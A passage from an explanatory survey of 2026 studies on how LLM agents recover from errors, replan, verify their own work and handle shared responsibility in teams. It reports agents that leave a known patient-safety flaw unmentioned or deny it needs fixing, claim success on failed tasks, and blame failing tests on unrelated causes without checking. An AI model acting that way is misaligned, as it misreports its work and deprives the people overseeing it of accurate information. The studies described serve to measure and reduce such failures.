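They interpret high costs as a sign that agents make many unnecessary calls. But an agent that gives up after one call and an agent that fails after twenty retries both score 1, so the measure can't show which error is more common.

### Recovery and model size

Zhu and colleagues also compared the study's six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in total size, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 points, while recovery rose by only 4.88. They conclude that larger models don't automatically become much better at recovering.

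The evidence for this is weak because the line summarises only six models from four developers. The models differ in training as well as size, and one unusual model can change the slope considerably. Two of the six, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B, are from the same family, and the second is about eleven times the size of the first. The larger model's success on fault-free tasks was 0.5 points higher than the smaller's in one set of runs and 6.5 points higher in another. Averaged over the four kinds of fault, its recovery was 0.1 points higher without the warning and 3.2 points higher with it. Both gains in task success are far below 17.85 points, so much of the overall trend may come from differences between developers.

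The fit shows that, among these models, a good score on fault-free tasks was a poor predictor of how well a model recovered from faults. It can't predict how much a given model would improve if it were ten times larger.

### Why agents repeat failed actions

Repetition is the easiest form of persistence to measure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a run as repetitive if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 28.9% of runs and another in 12.4%. The second model gave up even more often, and repetition frequently seemed to lead to giving up. So an agent can make both errors in one run, first repeating an action that can't work and then abandoning a task that another action might have completed.

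Agents may persist too long partly because their failed calls stay in the transcript. Most harnesses record a failed call and its error message so that the model can learn from them, but *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this can make small models more likely to repeat the call. Across six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the probability of repeating a call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

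Gumaan then paired the same call with a failure message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the harmful effect, and the failure message made little difference. A harness might therefore reduce repetition by replacing the failed call with a short note about what didn't work. But Gumaan's models are far smaller than those behind most current agents, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

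People also persist with goals for too long, a tendency known as the sunk-cost fallacy. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts an experiment on this tendency for language models. The results varied, and most models differed from the human average. Qwen3 32B was about as reluctant as people to abandon a goal but completed fewer goals, possibly because it chose worse replacements for the goals it gave up.

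### Replanning when the evidence changes

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies both errors in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. The agent chooses a skill, such as chopping or washing, and spends several steps on it. If its partner starts washing too, the agent should usually do something else. The paper counts each such change as a replan, although it replaces one skill rather than a detailed plan for the whole meal.

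The agent can't see which skill its partner has chosen, so it estimates a probability for each one and updates the estimate with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a skill ∝ old probability × likelihood of the partner's recent actions under that skill

Suppose the agent assigns an 80% probability to its partner chopping and 20% to its partner plating. The partner then walks towards the plates, which it would do 10% of the time when chopping and 90% when plating. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.08 for chopping and 0.18 for plating, so the probability of plating rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%.

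The agent compares the new action with its old estimate before updating. If it updated first, the new estimate might already explain the action, and the agent would miss the contradiction. It interrupts its current skill only if four conditions hold:

- The partner's actions are unlikely under the old estimate.
- That estimate was confident and had stayed the same for several updates.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
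- It hasn't replanned too recently.

Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with replanning every ten steps and with a separate LLM that judged when to replan. The table covers two kitchen layouts and three groups of partners that favoured different jobs. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the number of replans per episode.

| Layout and partners' preferred jobs | Bayesian trigger | Every ten steps | LLM judge |
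|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 / 2.0 | 1,490 / 43.0 | 1,480 / 119.0 |
| Open, chopping and potting | 337 / 1.8 | 515 / 15.0 | 403 / 34.0 |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 / 3.0 | 1,395 / 51.0 | 1,400 / 98.0 |
| Ring, plating and washing | 663 / 1.6 | 695 / 66.9 | 721 / 97.1 |
| Ring, chopping and potting | 231 / 7.5 | 218 / 76.3 | 201 / 110.6 |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 / 9.3 | 416 / 52.8 | 558 / 103.3 |

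In the first setting, the Bayesian trigger replanned 2.0 times per episode and the LLM judge 119 times, with similar rewards. The Bayesian agent led by 53 points, but its rewards had a standard deviation of 410, so the lead means little. The judge did better in three of the six settings shown. In a third layout that forces the cooks to rely on each other, every trigger did badly.

These results suggest that most of the judge's replans were unnecessary, but not that they did much harm. In the game, an extra replan mainly uses more computation, since there are no bookings to cancel.

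The experiment also doesn't establish that the Bayesian trigger chose especially good moments to replan. The fixed schedule replanned at least 15 times per episode, and Goel and colleagues didn't test one that replanned only two or three times. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) reviews nine works on when robots should replan and finds the same gap. None of the nine included random replanning as a control, and none compared a trigger at a range of thresholds with fixed schedules that used the same amount of computation. In a more limited comparison that the paper covers, a trigger beat fixed schedules in one domain but only matched them or did worse in others.

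There is better evidence that the trigger reduced persistence. Goel and colleagues measured how often an agent chose or continued an unsuitable skill even though it had correctly identified its partner's. On the open layout, ProAgent, an LLM agent without the trigger, did this in 41% of decisions where its identification was correct, compared with 20% for the Bayesian agent. The two agents identified the partner's skill almost equally well, with accuracies of 78% and 79%, so ProAgent's main problem was failing to use this information when deciding what to do.

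Putting the estimate in the model's prompt didn't solve this on its own. In the first setting, an agent with the estimate in its prompt but no trigger scored 1,190, while one with the trigger but no estimate in its prompt scored 1,405. The agent with only the trigger did better in most settings, but not all.

### Limits on replanning

A designer can also limit how often an agent replans. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B make a new plan at fixed intervals in Crafter, a survival game, and in a test of finding a route through an unfamiliar network. In both, the model did better when it planned at an intermediate frequency than when it never planned or planned before every action. In the route-finding test, the agent that always planned retraced its steps most often, which suggests that it kept changing direction.

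Their explanation is that an agent should make a new plan only if the expected improvement exceeds its cost:

cost of planning = computation + delay + instability

Instability is the loss from switching between plans, and it grows when the agent replans often and its plans are poor. The formula resembles Tewari's, but here switching disrupts the agent's own progress as well as anyone who relies on the plan.

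Models told to "plan only when necessary" often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 example games that mixed steps with and without planning. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for the length of each plan. The trained model slightly outscored the untrained 70B model, 0.387 to 0.379, and generated 85% less text. The examples were essential because, with reinforcement learning alone, the model played worse when it could plan than when it couldn't.

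For robots and other agents that have to act in real time, a slow replan can itself cause a failure. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) found that replanning gets slower as agents accumulate messages and records. In one navigation test, a replan took 2.3 seconds with one agent and 29.7 seconds with eight. Their controller, BRACE, shortens the planner's prompt and lets an agent replan only if something triggers a replan, enough steps have passed since the last one, and the current plan has had time to work. Repeated failures can override these two waiting periods.

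Such limits reduce needless replanning but can make the agent persist too long. On the conference trip, a waiting period would stop the agent from rearranging the itinerary whenever a price changed. But if the airline cancelled the flight just after the agent had made a new plan, the agent would have to keep a plan that could no longer work. An override based on repeated failures might not help, because a cancellation notice isn't a failed action. The agent needs an exception for any change that breaks a condition the remaining steps depend on.

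In another navigation test, an agent that never replanned succeeded 53.3% of the time. An agent that replanned about 4.5 times per episode had the same success rate and missed its deadline on 93.4% of replans. BRACE made replans fast enough to eliminate the missed deadlines, but its agent replanned just as often and still succeeded 53.3% of the time.

On a real robot arm, BRACE did reduce the number of replans. The table compares it with making one plan and with replanning without limits:

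| Task | One plan, success | No limits, success | No limits, replans | BRACE, success | BRACE, replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit | 8% | 24% | 3.4 | 40% | 1.9 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0% | 12% | 3.8 | 32% | 2.2 |

Replanning clearly helped here, and BRACE succeeded more often with fewer replans. But BRACE also shortens the prompts, so the improvement may come from faster replans rather than better-timed ones. The robot may also have replanned less because it succeeded more often and so had fewer reasons to replan.

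An agent can also lose track of a good plan without deciding to replace it. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing a puzzle game kept to its plan when the software stored its commitments outside the model. Without that store, it abandoned the plan at essentially every step where it would otherwise have followed it. The evidence comes from one game, and this measure applied to only two runs of the agent without the store. Still, the result suggests an agent may need a separate record of its plan as well as a good rule for changing it.

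### Shared responsibility and missed escalation

When several agents divide a task, the one that notices a problem may have to escalate it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams often fail to escalate problems, and often don't run the checks that would reveal them.

In the main example, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to select at least 27 of them for treatment at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

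Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how safely a team of its copies would work.

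A separate model read the sepsis transcripts to look for what had gone wrong. With Mythos Preview, the team was less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on real data, to discover that the program missed patients, or to attempt a fix once it had discovered this. Some agents said that another agent should fix the problem, argued that it didn't need fixing, or finished their own part without mentioning it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

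These behaviours explain much of the gap on the sepsis task, at least statistically. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage fell by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9, once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. On the news task, the reduction was only 16% and not statistically significant. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

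Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, who then decides what to do, didn't reliably close the gap. One likely reason is that coders who never test the whole program have nothing to report. Teams without any remedy discovered the harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs across the models. Members of those teams also couldn't message each other directly, but adding a group chat only partly helped, and only with two models. Having agents review one another's work wasn't reliable either.

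The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Making one coder responsible added 26 points on its own, and writing down the requirements added 15. The written requirements didn't lead to more testing, so they probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

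If separate agents booked the flight, hotel and museum for the conference trip, one agent would likewise need to check the whole itinerary and have the authority to change it.

Even that agent may face requirements that no plan can meet, as the sepsis teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's compromise between safety and cost as their standard. Outside an experiment, the agent would do better to tell the person who set the goals that they conflict and ask which matters more.

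## How many errors the check catches and how many are repaired

In the sepsis experiment, some agents never ran the test that would have revealed the problem. By contrast, Luo and colleagues found that ten agents working alone at a command line checked a complete solution 99.53% of the time. But the checks caught only about six in ten wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they caught.

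### Grading the first complete solution

Benchmarks normally grade only an agent's final work. If that is correct, the agent may have solved the task at the first attempt, or it may have found and fixed a mistake. Luo and colleagues therefore also graded each run at an earlier point. Their agents attempted the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times each, and the analysis had four steps:

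1. Three language models, acting as judges, read the record of a run and find the first complete solution. This is the earliest point at which the agent could have submitted its work. The solution may be wrong, but a plan or an unfinished draft doesn't count.
2. The judges look at the agent's first checks of that solution, up to the first change it makes in response. They record whether the checks expose an error, expose none, or give no usable result.
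3. A program repeats the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the environment, stops at the first complete solution, and runs the benchmark's official evaluator on it.
4. The researchers compare this grade with the result of the agent's own check and with the grade of its final work.

In one task, the agent has to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model GLM-5.2 filled in all the gaps, but one step used an equation in the wrong direction, and the official evaluator rejects that version. When the agent compiled the proof, it got an error message. It corrected the step and compiled again, and the final version passed. This run counts as a detected error and a successful repair.

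The labels are good but not perfect. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, the three judges individually got everything right in 77% to 87% of cases. Their majority vote should do somewhat better, but small differences between agents may still be noise.

The judges also labelled only the output of a check, so they recorded an exposed error when a command printed something that plainly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it. The share of errors that agents noticed may therefore be lower than the detection rate.

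### What the checks caught

The table puts four more measures beside the detection rate and pass reliability. All are conditional probabilities, averaged over the ten agents.

| Measure | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | P(agent checks, given a complete solution) | 99.53% |
| Detection rate | P(check reports an error, given a wrong solution) | 61.43% |
| Correct work passed | P(check passes the solution, given a correct one) | 90.25% |
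| Reliability of error reports | P(solution is wrong, given a reported error) | 92.65% |
| Pass reliability | P(solution is correct, given a pass) | 51.52% |
| Repair success | P(final solution is correct, given a wrong first solution and a reported error) | 49.36% |

The basic prompt didn't tell the agents to test their work, so the high checking rate isn't just a result of following instructions. The judges counted a check only if the agent gathered evidence, for example by running the program or inspecting a file it had produced, rather than just stating that the solution looked right.

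An error report was usually right, but a pass was little better than a coin toss. The figures also varied a good deal between agents. The table shows six of the ten, in percentages:

| Model | First solution correct | Detection rate | Pass reliability | Repair success | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 66 | 42 | 33 | 46 |
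| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |

The strongest models detected a smaller share of their errors than the weakest one did, but they may check just as carefully. A weak model probably makes many mistakes that any test run would expose, such as a program that crashes on launch. A strong model makes fewer of these, so its remaining errors are harder to find. To compare how well two models check, researchers would have to give them the same flawed work.

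### Why a pass means more from a better agent

Pass reliability rises down the table even though detection doesn't because, as in the earlier booking example, a pass means more when less of the work is flawed. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let *p* be the share of first solutions that are correct, *a* the share of correct solutions that the check passes, and *d* the detection rate. Leaving out the few checks without a usable result,

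pass reliability = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

The first term in the denominator stands for correct passes and the second for false acceptances. With the study's averages, *a* = 0.9025 and *d* = 0.6143. If 31% of first solutions are correct, close to the actual average of 31.93%, the result is

(0.31 × 0.9025) / (0.31 × 0.9025 + 0.69 × 0.3857) ≈ 0.51

If 80% are correct, the same check gives

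(0.80 × 0.9025) / (0.80 × 0.9025 + 0.20 × 0.3857) ≈ 0.90

This is an illustration from averages, not a measurement of any agent. An agent that got 80% right on the first attempt might well detect fewer of its remaining errors. But even if it detected 50% of them, its pass reliability would be about 88%.

A correct solution is 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.9025/0.3857), so a pass multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by 2.3, whatever they were before. Odds of 31 to 69 become roughly even, and odds of 4 to 1 become about 9 to 1. If 31% of solutions are correct before the check, an agent would need to detect about 95% of the wrong ones for 90% of the solutions that pass to be correct.

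Error reports become less reliable as the agent improves. With the same averages, about 93% of reports are right when 31% of first solutions are correct, but only about 61% are right when 80% of first solutions are correct. An agent that is usually right should therefore confirm an error before acting on the report, because a needless repair can damage correct work.

### What the agents gained by carrying on

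Despite these weaknesses, the agents' average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points after the first complete solution, from 31.93% to 57.34%. Gains ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, at 36.5 points. About 59.4% of its first solutions were wrong, its first checks exposed 48.9% of those, and it repaired 67.9% of the exposed errors. Multiplying the three gives 19.7%, so these repairs explain only about 20 points of the gain. The other 17 or so must have come mainly from wrong solutions whose errors the first check missed. By the same calculation for all ten agents, errors that the first check exposed account for about 18 of the 25.4 points. An agent that wrongly accepts a solution at the first check may therefore still correct it, because it may test something else before it submits.

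Across the ten agents, repair success correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery matters a great deal. However, some of the correlation is automatic, because every successful repair is also a correct final solution. A model that is good at repairing errors is also likely to be good at solving tasks without repair, so the correlation can't show how much better repair alone would raise accuracy.

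### Errors before there is a solution to check

The study covers only finished solutions. It leaves out plans and intermediate results, and with them much of the work in which an agent has to decide between revising and replanning. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this earlier stage in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench by seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people then reviewed the whole record and chose the final labels.

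Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible evidence that something was wrong. Half the runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. In many runs, then, the evidence appeared only after the agent had stopped making useful corrections. They note that this doesn't prove a correction was impossible by then, because they call a run unrecoverable only on the grounds that the agent didn't recover.

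Still, the timing is a reason to do some checking before the end. By then, an agent like the one that miscopied the flight's arrival date has already paid for the hotel and the museum.

### Tests that coding agents run on their own work

Software repair offers more evidence about finished work, because researchers can compare the tests an agent ran for itself with a benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never sees. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for about 6,000 runs by eight open models, counting only commands that ran a project's tests with a standard tool. Where such a test had passed, the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs. Pass reliability was therefore about 70%, higher than at the command line.

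It was much lower when agents built on their own earlier work. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents developed software features in 2 to 10 stages without being told whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The agents included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The new behaviour was correct in 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a passing test added almost no information.

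The result of the previous stage was far more informative:

| Previous stage | Next stage correct | Next stage correct when the agent's own test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Flawed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

This is an extreme case of the starting point's effect. After a flawed stage, most new work is flawed too, and a weak test can't change those odds much. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed it. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of these, which suggests that detection was the bigger obstacle here.

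A failing test didn't always lead to a repair either. The agent's last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent attributed the failure to something that was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. It had confirmed this in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the starting code.

Some studies report figures that sound worse, but they cover only runs that ended in failure. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 81–100% of failed software repairs by two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, had passed the agent's own tests. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. If an agent finds a mistake and fixes it, the run ends as a success and isn't counted.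 The figures therefore can't be compared with the 61.43% detection rate, and they don't give the chance that a passing result is wrong.

### What a passing test is evidence of

A test can pass without having anything to do with the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent's test passes because the output is text, but the output was also text before the fix.

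Researchers took the checks that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ran while fixing 110 bugs and repeated each one on three versions of the code: the original with the bug, the agent's version when it ran the check, and the developer's own fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code. These checks can show that the agent hasn't broken something else, but not that the bug is gone. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its fix with no better evidence than checks of this kind.

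Of the checks that distinguished the buggy code from the agent's version, 26.9% failed on the developer's fix. These failing checks tested a detail of the agent's solution, so using them to judge other solutions would mean rejecting correct ones.

Xu and Wu then tried telling the agent whether its passing test also passed on the original code. With this information, 13.6% of runs had no relevant evidence, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to think about its tests. The agent fixed about the same share of bugs in both cases, 66.8% with the information and 66.0% with the reminder.

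*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models write tests from a specification alone, then ran them on correct code by people and on flawed attempts at the same request:

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct code passed | Flawed code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |

Every model's tests rejected correct code in a large share of cases. Fable 5's tests accepted correct code most often but rejected very little flawed code. The rejection rate for flawed code comes from only seven software projects and has an uncertainty range of 1% to 29%.

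A better test writer can help. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of updating code after a library changes, tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24.0% of wrong repairs, while tests by a separate writer with the same instructions let through 7.0%. Smaller models produced fewer valid tests, so the gap may reflect the writer's ability more than its independence. More tests aren't necessarily better. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that stronger models write fewer tests but target them more precisely.

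### Whether writing and running tests pays off

If so many tests are weak, agents might do about as well without them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared models on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of all 500. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

The models differ in many other ways, so the study also changed the instructions. When instructed to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, although 54 tasks changed outcome, 27 in each direction. When instructed not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. That drop wasn't statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Part of the explanation may be that the agents' test files contained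 far more statements that print a value for the agent to read than assertions that check one automatically.

Lin and colleagues went further and stopped agents from running a project's code at all. This lowered the success rate of Claude Code and Codex by an average of only 1.25 percentage points on 200 tasks. Claude Code also used 56–62% fewer tokens.

The two studies make different comparisons, which may help explain why this result seems to conflict with the 25.4-point gain that Luo and colleagues measured after the first complete solution. Luo and colleagues followed each run from its first solution to its last. The other study compared whole runs, and an agent that can't run anything may reason more carefully before it settles on a solution. It can also still reread and change its code. The kind of task probably matters as well. A programmer can often see how to fix a bug from the source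 code, while many command-line tasks depend on how a particular machine responds.

Continuing to work after a test passes is likewise worthwhile for an agent that is still finding errors, but one that only repeats its tests can stop early. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first pass. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, it then submitted its code unchanged in 80–87% of these runs. They calculated that stopping as soon as the same code passed twice would have reduced the cost of 386 new runs by 22.8% and the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. With SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model changed its code much more often after a pass, the drop in tasks solved would have been 2.8 points.

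Reading code is a poor substitute for testing it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a second copy of the same model to estimate the chance that a finished solution was correct. It could read the files but not run the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. Given one correct and one wrong solution, it rated the correct one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

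Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount for correct and wrong solutions, so it was no better at identifying which ones to redo. Claude Opus 4.5 may have improved at this, from 55% to 64%, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

### Training a model on its own first solutions

Luo and colleagues tried to improve both detection and repair through training. The usual method, full-trajectory training, has a student model imitate complete runs by a stronger teacher. The student therefore sees how the teacher checks the teacher's solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's.

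In their alternative, the student works until it has a complete solution. The teacher then takes over in the same environment, checks the solution against the task, repairs any errors and checks again. The researchers keep only runs that end in a correct solution and remove the instructions that told the teacher to check. The student learns to imitate the teacher's part, with the student's own earlier work as context.

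They used GLM-5.2 as the teacher and trained three students on about 7,500 tasks each. Both methods used the same tasks for a given student. The table shows the percentage of benchmark tasks solved:

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Full-trajectory training | Training on own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
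| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

Training the students on their own solutions raised their TerminalBench2.1 scores by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points, 4.49 to 8.61 points more than full-trajectory training did. The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, which tests a kind of work that the training tasks didn't cover. Full-trajectory training lowered every student's score on that benchmark, while training on their own solutions lowered the smallest student's score by 2.2 points and raised the other two students' scores.

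Another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B varied only which model wrote the first solution. The student solved 33.3% of tasks after training on its own solutions and 29.2% after training on the teacher's. Training on solutions from two other Qwen models gave results in between. This fits the idea that a model learns best from its own mistakes, although results varied by several points between evaluation runs.

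The trained models needed fewer rounds of interaction but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Their first solutions improved by an average of 5.5 points, even though the training covered only what comes after a first solution. The net gain from later work grew by 7.2 points. This 7.2-point increase combines detection with repair, so it doesn't show whether the models became better at finding their errors or at fixing the ones they found.

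## Why agents accept their own flawed results

Agents miss many of their own errors even when they check, as the command-line agents did with about four in ten wrong solutions. That may seem odd, since checking a hotel booking takes much less work than finding a room. The usual argument for letting a model check itself has three premises:

1. Checking a result is easier than producing it.
2. A language model can use that advantage, so it judges results more reliably than it produces them.
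3. The model's mistakes when it checks are independent of its mistakes when it did the work.

For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can mean trying a huge number of combinations, but checking one only means looking at each link once.

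Other results are as hard to check as to produce. An agent can quickly confirm that a reservation has the right date, but it has to repeat the search to confirm that the room was the cheapest suitable one in the city or that no flight arrives before Thursday noon.

Independence matters because a check is only useful if it catches the errors the agent makes. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 bookings wrong, and its check catches 80% of booking errors in general. If the check also catches 80% of the agent's own errors, 4 wrong bookings get through. But if the agent misread the dates in all 20 cases and misreads them again when it checks, all 20 get through.

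### Whether models can use the advantage

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that a problem's difficulty for a computer program has much bearing on its difficulty for a language model. If a model mostly recalls patterns from its training, a check that is easy for a program may still be hard for the model.

The study tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of problem: graph colouring, the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

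GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then asked, in a second prompt, to judge it. If GPT-4 found a fault, its criticism was added to the next prompt and it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a program that was always right judged the solutions instead and told GPT-4 only whether each one was correct. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of 100 problems solved. The last two come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

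| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | External checker | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-critique helped on Blocksworld and hurt on the other three tasks. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and in the full self-critique loop it then produced worse ones until it ran out of rounds. It often cited edges that weren't in the graph.

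This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but a program that rejected every colouring would have scored 76.4%, because most were wrong. GPT-4 passed only 30 of the 500 colourings, and 25 of those were wrong.

Most of the external checker's benefit came from its verdicts rather than its advice. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the original prompt up to 15 times and let the checker pick out a correct answer, GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colouring problems and 68% of the Blocksworld problems. They conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, although in Blocksworld success rose from 60% to 87% when the checker also named the first mistake in the plan.

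Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, and allowed up to ten rounds of criticism. The table gives the percentage of problems Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In Logistics, the model plans deliveries by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid it guides a robot through rooms with locked doors.

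| Task | No critique | Self-critique | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

On most of these tasks, self-critique achieved more than two-thirds of the gain that a perfect checker would have, but less than a third on the harder Mini-Grid problems. Taking a majority vote among five critiques raised the Blocksworld score to 89.3%.

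The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, self-critique helped on Blocksworld, and Bohnet and colleagues tested only planning problems, not the Game of 24 or graph colouring. They point out that planning is a favourable case because the task's rules state exactly what each action requires and changes.

Better models probably explain part of the remaining difference. On Blocksworld, GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2% with self-critique and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve. Gemini also received 16 solved examples before it planned.

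The clearest evidence concerns the wording of the critique prompt, because Bohnet and colleagues varied it while keeping the model fixed. The full prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld and told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, verify that they held, and write down the resulting state. They then removed parts of the prompt and measured success on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks:

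| Critique prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Rules and step-by-step procedure | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to evaluate the plan carefully | 57.5% |

Without any critique, the model solved about 56% of the problems, so a general request to evaluate the plan was nearly useless. This was probably because the model accepted many wrong plans. Each round takes one call to plan and one to check, and the model made about 6,100 calls with the full procedure but only 3,400 with the general request, so it must have accepted plans much sooner with the general request.

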